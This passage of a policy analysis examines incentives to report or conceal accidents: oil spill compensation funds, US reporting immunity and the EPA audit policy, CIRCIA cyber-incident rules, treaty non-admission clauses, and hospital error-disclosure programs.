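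The largest claims came from the tanker's own insurer, QBE. The treaties count an owner's reasonable spending to limit the pollution as damage, so QBE could claim back its cleanup costs. It claimed the equivalent of about 35 million Singapore dollars, and the Fund made a provisional payment of $11 million nine months after the collision. An owner or insurer that responds quickly can therefore recover much of what it spends, which removes one reason to wait and see whether anyone notices the oil.

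### What a frank account costs the shipowner

An owner can escape liability by proving that the damage resulted from war, an exceptional natural event, sabotage by a third party, or a government's failure to maintain lights and other navigational aids. Victims lose much less from such a defense than they would have under the Kiev Protocol, because the Fund pays them if the owner is excused by a storm. The Fund can refuse if the oil came from an act of war or a warship, or if the claimant cannot prove that a ship was involved. A shipowner still has the same reason to blame the weather that Esmeralda's chairman had after the Baia Mare spill, but if the argument succeeded, fishers would still be paid, with money from oil companies.

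The owner loses its cap on liability only if it caused the damage intentionally, or recklessly and knowing that such damage would probably result. The 1969 version removed the cap for the owner's own fault. The 1992 change made it much safer for owners to be honest about ordinary negligence, since an owner can admit to a badly trained officer or a missed repair without owing more. An owner that knowingly sent out a ship likely to break up still has a strong reason to withhold its maintenance records from victims.

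The crew, the pilot, the charterer and the salvors have similar protection, and victims can sue them only if they acted intentionally or with the same kind of recklessness. This channeling is narrower than in the nuclear conventions. It doesn't mention the classification societies that inspect and certify ships, and the Fund may try to recover its payments from anyone outside the protected group. According to IOPC Funds (2025), the Fund is still pursuing one such society, the American Bureau of Shipping, over the *Prestige*, a tanker lost off Spain in 2002. A court in Bordeaux ruled that the Fund had sued too late, and both the Fund and the French government have appealed. The Fund is also claiming against money set aside by the owner and insurer of the dredger in the Singapore collision. Blame therefore still matters, but victims don't have to wait for these disputes to end before they are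 paid. Without the crew's protection, a surveyor who missed corrosion in a hull has more to fear from a candid report than the sailors on board.

### Spills from ships that nobody can identify

On February 17, 2021, tar began washing up along Israel's whole Mediterranean coast. No ship had reported a spill. The Fund had decided in 2002 that it could pay for oil pollution from an unidentified ship if the claimant showed that the oil came from a ship as defined in the treaty. This means the claimant must show that the oil came from a tanker, and not from a pipeline, a platform or a cargo ship's engine room.

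IOPC Funds' *Record of Decisions of the July 2021 Sessions* (2021) describes how Israel met this test. Two Israeli laboratories identified the tar as crude oil. The Fund's experts took samples and found that they came from a single source. There were no crude oil platforms or pipelines in the area, so the remaining possible source was a passing tanker. The oil's composition also suggested crude oil washing, in which a crew cleans the cargo tanks by spraying them with crude. The experts therefore concluded that somebody had dumped it illegally. In July the Fund's executive committee agreed unanimously to pay. Israel estimated the cost of its response at about £12 million.

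The definition of a ship matters in such cases. The original treaty covered only vessels "actually carrying oil in bulk as cargo", as IOPC Funds (2020) note in a paper on an earlier mystery spill in Portugal. It might not have covered a tanker washing its empty tanks on the way home. The 1992 wording covers any seagoing vessel built to carry oil in bulk, with some conditions for ships that can also carry other cargo.

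Israel's investigators thought the *Emerald*, a tanker carrying 90,000 tonnes of Iranian crude to Syria, was probably responsible. But their evidence was circumstantial, and Lloyd's List quotes the assessment that it was "not enough to go to court". Whoever ran the tanker presumably knew about the dumping from the start, never warned anyone, and paid nothing. Israel found out when the tar arrived, and oil importers around the world covered the claims the Fund accepted. The tar also reached Lebanon, which has not joined the Fund.

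Paying for mystery spills could make it easier for polluters to stay hidden. A government that needs to prove only that some tanker spilled the oil has less reason to spend money finding out which one. The Fund's members have the opposite interest, because their companies pay if nobody finds the owner. Several members asked the Fund to keep looking, and the case was still open four years later.

Finding a wreck may not be enough to identify who is liable. The barge *Gulfstream* capsized off Tobago in February 2024 and released an estimated 4,650 tonnes of fuel oil, some of which reached the Dutch island of Bonaire. The barge had no insurer, and nobody has established who owned it. Angola detained the barge's tug, *Solo Creed*, in May for entering restricted oil fields, but it escaped in November. By the end of 2025 the Fund had paid about $6.5 million. Trinidad and Tobago contributed nothing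 that year because no company there received enough oil to owe a levy.

### Have the funds improved reporting?

The duty to report a spill comes from a different treaty, MARPOL, the 1973 convention on pollution from ships. It requires a ship's master to report an actual or probable discharge without delay, usually to the nearest coastal state. The liability treaties do not mention this duty. An owner whose crew reports late keeps the cap on its liability, and the victims receive the same compensation whether or not anyone warned them.

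Once the damage passes the cap, the treaties alone never make it cheaper for a shipowner to report a spill than to hide it, as with the capped nuclear operator. But an insured owner gains little by hiding a spill, because insurance covers most or all of what it owes, so even a modest penalty from outside the treaties could change its decision.

The United States has its own oil pollution fund and does not belong to the international one. Under its Oil Pollution Act of 1990, an owner that knows of a spill and fails to report it loses its cap on liability. If that rule applied to the Singapore spill, with damage of 73 million and an owner's limit of 8 million, staying silent would cost the owner more on average than reporting once the chance of discovery passed about 11%. Unlike a fixed penalty, the loss of a cap has more effect as the damage grows, but it would not deter an owner whose only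 asset is the ship.

No study appears to isolate the effect of the compensation funds on how often, or how quickly, ships report spills. Such a study would have to compare similar ships and waters inside and outside the system, and allow for spills that nobody finds. There is clearer evidence on how surveillance affects covert discharges. Aerial patrols over the Baltic counted 763 illegal oil spills in 1989 and fewer than 150 a year by the mid-2010s, with no comparable cut in flying. The prospect of detection probably contributed, but ports also made it easier to hand over oily waste during those years. The Fund already existed in 1989, so its creation can't explain the drop.

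Satellites cover more of the sea, but their alerts are useful only if someone checks them. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2025 that EU countries followed up fewer than half of the satellite alerts about possible spills and confirmed pollution in 7% of cases. An alert may turn out to be algae, and a real slick may break up before a boat or aircraft arrives. A crew deciding whether to dump oil at night may still face a low chance of discovery.

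People on board sometimes provide better evidence. In 2013 a newly hired engineer told British authorities that a Princess Cruise Lines ship was using a hidden pipe to discharge oily waste. Senior engineers had the pipe removed and told others to lie. The company pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed in 2016 to pay $40 million. The international oil funds played no part because they do not cover cruise ships. But the case suggests that crews hide discharges more to avoid prosecution and the cost of proper disposal than to avoid paying victims.

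Prosecution can also frighten crews who hid nothing. In 2007 a drifting crane barge hit the tanker *Hebei Spirit*, which was anchored off South Korea. The Korean authorities kept the tanker's master and chief officer in the country for about 18 months, partly in jail. The Civil Liability Convention protects such officers from most claims by victims, but it does not stop a prosecutor from using their reports. Under non-binding international guidelines from 2006, states should respect seafarers' right not to incriminate themselves, but this is weaker protection than use immunity for the reports that MARPOL requires seafarers to make.

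### Where the money runs short

If accepted claims exceed the ceiling, every claimant receives the same percentage. If a spill caused 600 million SDR of damage, victims who depend on the 1992 Fund would get about 34% of their losses, while those in a country that has joined the Supplementary Fund could get everything. The Supplementary Fund did not yet exist at the time of the *Prestige* spill, so only about €172 million was available under the treaties. Spanish courts later put the losses at well over €1 billion. The 1992 Fund was supposed to avoid disputes over fault, but its low ceiling gave Spain and its citizens a reason to seek a finding of recklessness, because only that could open the way to more money.

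Victims in some countries can use only the shipowner's layer. IOPC Funds (2025) reports that, as of March 2025, 145 states had joined the 1992 liability convention but only 122 had joined the Fund. Indonesia, across the strait from Singapore, is outside the Fund. If the oil from the *Marine Honour* had drifted south, Indonesian fishers would have had to share the owner's 8 million dollars with all the other claimants. The treaties also cover only persistent oil. When the tanker *Stena Immaculate* was in a collision off England in March 2025, it was carrying jet fuel, which evaporates too readily to count as persistent, and Marine Link's *IOPC Funds Not Relevant to Stena Immaculate Collision* (2025) reports that the treaties did not apply. A similar treaty for chemicals and other hazardous cargo may come into force in 2027.

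The newest problem is the "shadow fleet", older tankers that carry sanctioned oil, often with hidden owners and little or no reliable insurance. *The Potential Impact of Sanctions on the International Liability and Compensation Regime* (IOPC Funds, April 2026) put the fleet's size at between 600 and 1,100 ships. An international database listed about 520 vessels of all kinds as flying false flags. The Fund's treaties make no exception for sanctioned oil, so after a spill the Fund might have to pay the owner's share as well as its own. In January 2026, two such tankers carrying a total of about 164,000 cubic meters of crude got into difficulty in the Mediterranean and needed help from tugs.

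These ships probably fail to report incidents because their owners want to avoid detection, not because they fear compensation claims. Many falsify their positions or switch off the transponders that broadcast them, and a call to the coast guard would reveal a ship its owner is trying to hide. In the first section's model, the owner's main loss is *c*, the cost of the truth coming out, which could include the ship, its cargo and its future trade.

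### Does pooling make shipowners careless?

The usual objection to pooled funds is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. The treaties allow it. Once damage passes the cap, the shipowner pays nothing more if the spill gets worse, so it has little financial reason to buy equipment that would make a disaster smaller. Oil companies pay by the tonne and get no discount for hiring safer ships. A refiner that spent an extra dollar a tonne on better tankers would still pay the same penny toward the damage from the *Marine Honour*.

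Defenders of the system can answer that owners still pay for most spills. In 2025 the association of the main shipping insurers reminded the Fund's members that a 2016 review had found that shipowners bore 86% of the cost of claims. Many spills cost less than the cap on the owner's liability, and owners of small tankers have agreed to pay more than the treaty requires. For example, when the *Terranova* sank in the Philippines in 2024, its owner's treaty limit was 4.51 million SDR, but under a voluntary agreement the owner and insurer will reimburse the Fund up to a total of 20 million SDR. However, the *Hebei Spirit* case was still open at the time of the 2016 review, and a very large spill can shift much of the cost to oil companies.

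Owners also risk losing the ship and paying higher premiums, and safety inspections apply whoever pays for damage. According to ITOPF, an industry-funded group that advises on spills, tanker spills of more than 7 tonnes fell from about 79 a year in the 1970s to about 6 in the 2010s. This decline is hard to reconcile with the idea that the funds made the industry as a whole careless, but it doesn't prove that pooling is harmless, because double hulls and stricter inspections probably caused much of it.

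The objection is much stronger for owners without real insurance. The *Agia Zoni II*, which sank near Piraeus in 2017, had a €2 million policy that excluded the kind of oil it was carrying, according to Comité Maritime International's *The IOPCFunds*. The insurer later went into liquidation. The Fund settled the main cleanup contractor's claim for €12 million and has been trying to recover the owner's share of €5.77 million. After a spill from the *Nesa R3* off Oman, the Fund considered dropping its claim because neither the owner nor the insurer had assets. In such cases, the Fund can recover little from careless shipowners, so importers who were careful pay for the damage.

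Governments can also leave costs for the pool to cover. Since 2016 the Fund has postponed payment of a government's own claims if the country is two or more years behind with its reports on oil imports, or if its companies are equally late with their contributions. Sixteen states were in this position at the end of 2025. One was Russia, where two tankers more than fifty years old had broken apart in a storm in December 2024 and spilled several thousand tonnes of fuel oil. The Fund has no equivalent penalty for a government that is slow to warn its neighbors about a spill.

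The fund's staff have also reminded member states that they might become liable if they let tankers sail under their flags without the required insurance certificate. This risk gives governments a reason to check insurers before a voyage, but after an accident it also gives a ship registry a reason to withhold files that may be the only way to find the owner.

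## Immunity and lower penalties for prompt reports in US law

American pollution law attaches legal consequences to reporting a spill, whereas the international oil funds pay victims the same amount whether or not the ship's crew reported it. A plant manager who hides a spill can go to prison, but prosecutors may not use a prompt report as evidence against that manager. The federal government also lowers fines for companies that disclose their own violations. A newer law will protect mandatory reports of cyberattacks more broadly once its rules are final.

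### The duty to report a spill

The Clean Water Act requires the person in charge of a ship or plant to notify the federal government immediately on learning of an illegal discharge of oil or a hazardous substance. The Act's section on spills, *Oil and hazardous substance liability* in the U.S. Code, sets a penalty of up to five years in prison for failing to do so. In return, prosecutors may not use the notice as evidence against "any such natural person", unless the charge is perjury or making a false statement. Prosecutors can still charge the person who reported the spill, but this use immunity means they have to prove the charge with other evidence.

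The immunity used to be wider. It protected any person in charge and covered "information obtained by the exploitation of such notification", meaning evidence that investigators found by following leads in the notice. Companies relied on it. In a case published by the Environmental Law Reporter (1972), the government charged Mobil Oil using facts it learned by following up the company's own notice. The government argued that the immunity did not extend to a corporate owner, but the court sided with Mobil.

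Congress narrowed the immunity clause in 1990, the year after the *Exxon Valdez* spill in Alaska. It inserted the word "natural", which excluded companies, and deleted the words that protected evidence derived from a report. It also raised the maximum prison term for failing to report from one year to five. The federal agency that receives a notice now had to alert any American state the spill might reach, but the requirement did not mention Canada or Mexico.

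Since then, prosecutors have been able to use evidence found through a manager's call, such as a corroded valve, against both the manager and the company. They can also use the call itself against the company. A manager might invoke the Fifth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids compelled self-incrimination, but companies have no such right.

The Superfund law of 1980, which covers chemical releases and contaminated sites, still has the older and wider immunity. It protects "any such person" who reports a release and keeps evidence derived from the report out of criminal cases. Failing to report can bring up to three years in prison, or five for a repeat offense. The law does not cover petroleum, so a company that reports a solvent leak has better protection than one that reports a diesel leak.

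Neither law protects anyone from civil penalties. In *United States v. Allied Towing Corporation* (1978), a company that had reported its own spills argued that the resulting penalties were really criminal and that the government had misused the company's reports. The Supreme Court settled the question two years later in a case against L. O. Ward, an Oklahoma driller who had reported a leak about ten days after it happened. The Court held that his $500 penalty was civil, so the government could use his report to impose it.

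Victims can also use a notice to claim damages, and governments can use it to recover cleanup costs. Under the Oil Pollution Act, a company that fails to report an oil spill loses both the cap on its liability and the defense that a natural disaster or a third party caused the spill. An American company in Esmeralda's position after Baia Mare therefore could not hide an oil spill and then escape liability by blaming the weather.

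### One spill, reported at once or late

Suppose a valve fails at a riverside fuel depot at 2 a.m., spilling diesel into the river, and the manager finds out at 4 a.m. The manager could call the federal hotline within ten minutes, and crews would have floating barriers in place before dawn. Or the manager could say nothing until a fisherman finds the oil the next afternoon.

The cleanup costs and damages below are invented. The civil penalty is the statutory maximum an agency can impose without going to court, before inflation adjustments. The criminal fine is $500,000, the usual federal maximum for a company convicted of a felony.

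| | Reported at once | Reported after discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | $2,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Damages to fishermen and others | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Civil penalty for the spill | $125,000 | $125,000 |
| Criminal fine for silence | None | $500,000 |
| Total for the company | $2,625,000 | $4,625,000 |
| The manager | Prosecutors cannot use the notice against the manager | Up to five years in prison for silence |

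If the company considered only these bills, staying silent would cost less on average whenever the chance of discovery was below about 57%. Waiving the civil penalty for a prompt report would lower that threshold only to 54%, because cleanup and damages make up most of the bill.

A manager's interests differ from the company's because the company usually pays for a spill, while an employee who hides one risks prison. The law therefore puts the strongest pressure on the person who has to report the spill. The employer can still press the manager to stay quiet, and a prosecutor has to prove when the manager learned of the spill.

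The law gives less encouragement to someone who is already late. The immunity covers notices "received pursuant to" a paragraph that requires immediate notice, so a manager who calls after twelve hours cannot be sure of protection, and the call would help prove the delay. Someone who panics and fails to report at first may then decide that it is safer to stay silent.

No study appears to measure whether the 1990 changes made people report more or fewer spills. Such a study would be difficult because Congress increased the punishment for failing to report and reduced the protection for reports at the same time.

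### The EPA's audit policy

Most environmental violations are less dramatic than a burst tank, and often only the company can find them. Occidental Petroleum, for example, had to check 140,000 points for leaks at its Texas plants. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) describes how companies in the early 1990s reported problems that regulators might never have found and received large fines. Several American states responded by making internal audits confidential, so that opponents could not obtain them or use them in court. Some also gave companies immunity for violations they reported and corrected.

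The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considered such laws too generous and threatened to take regulatory powers away from states that adopted them. In 1995 it introduced its own audit policy, which reduces penalties but keeps nothing secret. According to the EPA, a company must meet nine conditions to get the full reduction:

- It found the violation through an audit or a compliance management system.
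- It found the violation voluntarily, and not through monitoring that the law already required.
- It disclosed the violation in writing within 21 days, or sooner if another law demands it.
- It did so before a regulator would probably have found the violation or heard about it from someone else.
- It corrected the violation and repaired any harm, usually within 60 days of discovery.
- It took steps to prevent a recurrence.
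- It had not committed the same or a closely related violation at that site in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across its sites in the past five.
- The violation caused no serious actual harm, posed no imminent and substantial danger, and broke no existing order or settlement.
- It cooperated with the agency.

The 21 days start when any employee or agent has reasonable grounds to believe that a violation may have occurred. Executives therefore cannot gain time by keeping bad news from reaching them. This rule is stricter than Article 17 of the 2001 articles on prevention, under which the duty to warn begins when the state learns of an emergency.

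An environmental fine normally has one part based on the gravity of the violation and another that takes away what the company saved by breaking the law. A company that meets all nine conditions pays none of the gravity-based part. If it meets every condition except the first, it pays a quarter of that part. The EPA can still collect the savings in both cases. It also promises not to recommend criminal prosecution of companies that qualify, and not to routinely request audit reports.

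Suppose the gravity part of the penalty is $200,000 and the company saved $50,000. If regulators catch the company, it pays $250,000, but if it discloses a violation found in an audit, it pays at most $50,000. Disclosure is cheaper on average if the chance of getting caught exceeds 20%. If the company found the violation by accident, it pays $100,000 after disclosing it, and the threshold is 40%. These figures leave out the cost of the repair, which a company might avoid by keeping quiet.

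The policy follows much of the economic literature's advice. It lowers the penalty when the authority probably has no evidence of its own, as Kaplow and Shavell recommend, and it rewards monitoring without removing the whole penalty, as Arlen and Kraakman suggest. But it is a guideline for officials, and a company cannot enforce it in court.

The discount is mostly unavailable for dangerous accidents. A spill that poisons a town's drinking water would fall under the exclusion for serious harm, and the company would have to report it immediately anyway. The exclusion is understandable, because few voters would accept a lower fine for poisoning a river, but it leaves the penalty unchanged for the incidents in which an early report would help most.

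The EPA's audit policy was still in force in 2026. Companies now submit most civil disclosures through an online system, which the agency says processes routine cases automatically. Goldberg Segalla's *Changes in EPA Audit Policy Q&A Promotes Voluntary Self-Disclosure* reports that roughly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations between 1995 and 2020. The law firm Kelley Drye argues in *Environmental Auditing and Penalty Mitigation under the Trump Administration* that companies disclosed more willingly under earlier administrations that enforced the law less aggressively. Some research suggests the opposite.

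### What companies disclose, and why

Pfaff and Sanchirico compared 137 cases under the EPA's audit policy, covering about 3,400 violations, with more than 18,000 ordinary enforcement cases from 1994 to 1999. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the violations that companies disclosed, but only 17.0% of those the EPA found itself. The disclosed violations also appeared less serious, judging by the proposed fines before any discount. In one group of 600 disclosed violations, 511 concerned the telephone company GTE's failure to tell authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid at its sites.

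The figures do not show that companies were hiding serious violations. The policy excludes serious harm and anything found through required monitoring, which presumably removes many emissions cases. Paperwork can also matter, as Pfaff and Sanchirico acknowledge, because emergency services need to know which chemicals are on a site. With better stock records, chemists would have known to test the Rhine for endosulfan after the Sandoz fire.

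The pattern seems to have continued. Winston & Strawn's *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations* (2018) puts disclosures through the online system at about 545 a year, more than half of them under the law on emergency planning and chemical inventories.

Evidence on whether enforcement encourages disclosure is conflicting. Short and Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) combined data on facilities' use of the audit policy with their enforcement histories. Facilities were more likely to disclose a violation if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, and also if the law gave them immunity for what they disclosed. This supports combining enforcement with immunity, but regulators do not choose their targets at random and may have concentrated on facilities that had more violations to disclose.

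*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased use of the policy. It compared all 551 companies that disclosed violations between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 companies that had not used the policy but whose violations had been discovered. Large companies were more likely to use the policy than small ones. The comparison group may explain the different result. Regulators often find violations through inspections, so this group probably included many companies they were already watching closely. The study can help explain why some violators disclose and others do not, but it provides less evidence about how enforcement affects companies in general.

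Stafford's *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* (2007) used hazardous waste records and found that facilities that reported themselves were less likely to be inspected later. Facilities with poor compliance records benefited more than those with good ones, and frequently inspected facilities were more likely to disclose. These findings give some support to the concern in Stafford's theoretical work that a company might confess to something small to keep inspectors away, though the inspection data cannot show how many companies had that motive.

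Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, mentioned in the first section, is more encouraging. It found improvements in both compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also moved their attention away from the companies in this study, so compliance could have looked better only because inspectors found fewer violations, but the improvements in environmental performance are harder to explain that way. However, companies chose whether to disclose, and those already determined to clean up might have done so without the policy.

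These studies concern routine violations and commitments to self-policing, and none measures how quickly companies report an accident. They offer reasonable evidence that companies respond to how regulators treat them, but little evidence on whether lower penalties would lead companies to report a dangerous spill sooner.

### Protection for reports of cyberattacks

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) protects companies as well as individuals. It will require organizations in sectors such as energy, water and health care to report serious cyberattacks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing one has occurred. They will have 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

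The U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government* protects companies that submit required reports. Nobody can sue a company for submitting one. Courts and regulators at every level of government may not admit as evidence the report or any drafts or other records made solely to prepare it, and opponents in a lawsuit cannot demand them. Regulators may not base an enforcement action on information they obtained only through the report, unless they accept such reports as meeting their own reporting requirements. The public cannot obtain the report through freedom of information laws, and CISA must conceal the victim's identity when it passes on warnings.

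Plaintiffs can still obtain the underlying facts. If an engineer emailed the board a warning about an unpatched server a month before the attack, customers who sue can demand that email. A company therefore loses little by telling CISA what happened, but it gains no general immunity for poor security, and customers can still sue over the attack itself.

CIRCIA treats a failure to report more mildly than the Clean Water Act does. If CISA suspects an unreported attack, it can ask the company for information, and the U.S. Code gives an answer at that stage the same protection as an ordinary report. If the company does not answer within 72 hours, CISA can issue a subpoena and go to court to enforce it. CISA may pass what it obtains by subpoena to prosecutors or regulators, so a company that waits too long loses much of the benefit of reporting.

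None of this has yet been tested on mandatory reports, because the final rule is late. CISA proposed a version in April 2024 and missed its legal deadline of October 2025. The government later aimed for September 2026, according to Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026). The rule went to the White House for review on October 1 and was still there on November 10, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. The draft is not public, according to the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, so companies do not know how much CISA has changed the proposal or whether the rule will cover them.

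CIRCIA is an imperfect model for pollution reporting, because a company that reports a cyberattack is usually a victim itself. Its ban on using reports as evidence also binds only American authorities. If a foreign customer obtained a report, a court abroad could decide under its own law whether to admit it.

### Could a treaty protect a warning?

A treaty cannot threaten a state with prison for failing to give a warning, because no prosecutor has authority over governments. It could, however, provide that a warning is not an admission of responsibility and that nobody may use it as evidence in a claim. Such a provision can be short. The U.S. Code's *Requirement to notify Coast Guard of release of objects* bars prosecutors, in one sentence, from using an individual's notice about an object blocking a waterway, with the usual exception for lies.

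Similar clauses already exist in other areas of international law. The World Trade Organization's agreement on subsidies requires governments to report their own subsidies to the other members. Under Article 25.7, reporting a measure does not prejudge its legality or effects. The organization also regularly reviews its members' trade policies, under rules stating that the reviews are not meant as a basis for enforcing obligations or settling disputes.

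Aviation has a related rule in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. A country where an aircraft crashes must notify the other countries concerned, such as those where the aircraft was registered and built. The sole purpose of the investigation that follows is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. The annex restricts the release of witness statements and cockpit recordings, but a national authority may still allow their release if the benefits outweigh the harm. These provisions protect the investigation more than the first notice, and airliner crashes are usually hard to hide.

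International courts also disregard admissions that governments make in failed settlement talks. That practice would not clearly protect a ministry that warns a neighboring government before negotiations begin. The Early Notification Convention offers no such protection, and under the 2001 articles on prevention, a warning does not affect claims.

The first section's example shows when a non-admission clause might make a difference. The source state has caused damage of 100, which a warning would reduce to 80, and silence costs it 22.5 on average. If the affected state has a one in four chance of proving a lack of due diligence, warning costs the source state 20 on average, which is cheaper than silence. If the warning raises that chance to one in two, the cost rises to 40. For warning to remain cheaper, a clause would have to keep the chance below about 28%.

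Excluding only the notice from evidence might not protect the source state. Once the affected state knows which plant leaked, it can take samples, question former employees and request inspection records. In 1990, Congress let prosecutors use this kind of evidence derived from a notice. A treaty that excluded such evidence would give the source state much stronger protection, but victims could lose a valid claim because the source state had warned them. Judges would also have to work out what the affected state would have discovered by itself.

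A narrower clause could exclude from evidence the notice and any records made solely to prepare it, as CIRCIA does, but still allow the use of older documents and independent measurements. It would protect an official who explains frankly what went wrong, but not an inspector who ignored a cracked tank the year before. National courts would also have to respect the clause, because victims abroad may sue the operator using facts from the ministry's warning. The clause would matter less under strict liability, where victims do not need to prove fault.

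Experience with subsidies suggests that protection alone is not enough. Many members of the World Trade Organization report their subsidies late or not at all, even though a report does not count as an admission. A treaty on accidents could protect only prompt warnings and let a tribunal draw conclusions against a state that stayed silent. But a state that missed the deadline would be in the same position as the depot manager after twelve hours, so the treaty would also need to give late warnings some smaller protection.

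## Hospitals that admit errors and offer payment

A law can protect a warning but still leave the person who gives it exposed to victims' claims. Some American hospitals address such claims directly through disclosure-and-offer programs, in which they tell patients about errors, apologize, and offer compensation before the patients sue. Researchers have measured claims and costs before and after these programs began, so the best figures on what happens when the party at fault admits an error before being sued come from medicine.

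### From the error to the offer

The University of Michigan Health System started its error disclosure program in July 2001. Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010) describe how it works in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*. After staff, patients, relatives or lawyers report an injury, a risk manager with clinical experience leads an investigation and talks with the patient during it. If the hospital made an error, it admits fault and offers compensation. If not, it explains its conclusion and, if necessary, defends itself vigorously.

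The investigators have to judge whether the care was good enough, not whether the hospital could win in court. *Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths* (2025) calls this a significant shift for hospitals. Patients should always get an honest explanation, but they get an apology and an offer of payment only when the care was not reasonable.

Proto (2007), a medical magazine, describes a case in Michigan. A pathologist concluded from a woman's biopsy that her lung cancer had returned, and her doctor told her she might have as little as six months to live. Two years later she was still alive, and the hospital found that the pathologist had mistaken inflammation for cancer. It confirmed the error with other pathologists and told her. She first claimed $250,000 for her distress, then accepted less than $100,000 and came back as a patient. Richard Boothman, the hospital's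 chief risk officer, said he might not have apologized if half of the other pathologists had also seen cancer.

### What happened to claims and costs

The approach began at the veterans hospital in Lexington, Kentucky, after two lawsuits had cost it more than $1.5 million. Steve Kraman, its chief of staff, started investigating bad outcomes early so that the hospital could defend itself better. He then learned that a drug error had killed a patient whose estranged family asked no questions when they claimed her body. Kraman told them about the error, and the hospital paid $225,000. The chance of discovery, which is part of the first section's model, was close to zero in this case, so the hospital would almost certainly have paid nothing if it had stayed silent. In 1987 it made such disclosures mandatory.

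California Healthline's *MEDICAL MISTAKES* reports that Kraman and Hamm (1999), in *Risk management*, compared Lexington's total liability payments from 1990 to 1996 with those of 35 similar veterans hospitals and found that only six paid less. Proto adds that Lexington had 88 claims and paid an average of $15,622, while the average settlement across the veterans system was $205,000. The averages exaggerate the difference, because a hospital that looks for errors will also pay for minor ones. Kraman said it was impossible to tell how much of the saving was luck.

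The Michigan study covers 1,131 claims between 1995 and 2007. For the period after the change, the table's rates and costs start in February 2003, when the program was in full operation, and its other figures start in July 2001.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims a month per 100,000 patient visits and discharges | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits a month per 100,000 visits and discharges | 2.13 | 0.75 |
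| Liability costs per $1,000 of operating revenue | $18.91 | $7.78 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Claims paid per year | 53.2 | 31.7 |

Lawsuits account for just over half of the fall in new claims and about nine-tenths of the fall in costs. The rate of claims that never became lawsuits also fell, but the drop was not statistically significant.

The study had no comparison hospital, claims were falling across Michigan in the later years, and the state had tightened its malpractice law in 1994. Kachalia and colleagues therefore conclude only that a hospital can run such a program without raising its costs. The hospital's actuaries had expected a stable rate of claims, and its total costs from 2003 to 2008 were about 39% below their forecast. This is some evidence that the program helped, although a forecast based on the hospital's past experience could have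 missed the statewide decline.

Staff at Michigan also filed 15,650 incident reports with risk managers in the 2008 fiscal year, up from 2,660 in 2001. Arlen and Kraakman's theory suggests a reason to expect fewer reports, since each one could now lead directly to a payment. But the program cannot explain the whole increase, because reports had already risen from 360 to 2,622 between 1998 and 2000. The count also includes near misses and any other concern, so it does not measure errors.

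The University of Illinois hospital in Chicago started a similar program in 2006. The National Academy of Medicine's *More hospitals begin to apply lessons from seven pillars process* describes a case in which the hospital confirmed that a surgical error had killed a woman, told her family, apologized, and provided a settlement for her young children. An evaluation for the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality found that claims fell by about 42%, lawsuits by 47% and costs per claim by 51%. The mean time to close a claim fell from 4 years to 2.4, and incident reports rose by 52%. The researchers tracked trends over five years before the program and seven years after, which is stronger than comparing two averages, but again they had no comparison hospital.

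*Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism* (Mello, Kachalia and colleagues, 2017) followed events from 2013 to 2015 at two academic medical centers and some of their community hospitals, which had a program for admitting errors and offering payment. In 91% of cases, the event did not meet the program's criteria for compensation. When the hospitals did pay, the median was $75,000. Stanford Health Policy's *In patient injury cases, revealing facts & offering apology does not lead* reports that there were 989 events and that only 5% led to claims or lawsuits. It compares the $75,000 with a national median of about $225,000 for plaintiffs who won malpractice lawsuits. That comparison overstates the program's savings, because people with small losses rarely take a case to court.

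Kachalia, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs*, compared the Massachusetts hospitals with others that had no program. Trends in new claims and legal defense costs improved at some of the hospitals with programs. Other outcomes did not change significantly, and liability trends did not worsen at any of these hospitals. The results were more modest than those from Michigan or Illinois, as one might expect from a study that accounts for changes affecting every hospital.

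Even this result is disputed. LeCraw, Montanera and Mroz (2023), in *Reassessing the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims*, reexamined the 2018 study and found "three serious flaws" in its statistical analysis. They do not oppose disclosure programs, and had helped write a different 2018 study, of a program in Tennessee, which supporters cite as evidence that hospitals can be open without large increases in liability.

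More recent reviews have not settled the question. A 2024 review, *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims*, found five studies of disclosure programs or apology laws. Three reported fewer claims and lower costs, and a fourth had mixed results. A 2025 presentation for the Betsy Lehman Center, a patient safety agency in Massachusetts, described the programs as best practice but acknowledged that strong evidence of their effectiveness had been lacking, especially for patients and families. Together, the studies provide fairly good evidence that a well-run program does not raise a hospital's costs, but weaker evidence that it lowers them.

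### The patients who never sue

In *Disclosure of medical injury to patients* (2007), David Studdert, Michelle Mello and colleagues modeled how disclosure would affect litigation. They concluded that forecasts of fewer or cheaper lawsuits did not hold up, and they thought the more pressing question was how much litigation would grow. Most injured patients never sue, and a hospital that tells them about an error may give them a reason to.

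Proto cites a common estimate that only one in five serious injuries from negligence leads to a lawsuit. Suppose a hospital negligently injures 100 patients, 20 of whom would sue without disclosure. If the hospital tells all 100 and half of those 20 decide not to sue because it was honest, it avoids 10 lawsuits. But it has also informed the 80 patients who would not have sued. If one in eight of them now sues, the hospital is back to 20 lawsuits, and if one in four does, it faces 30.

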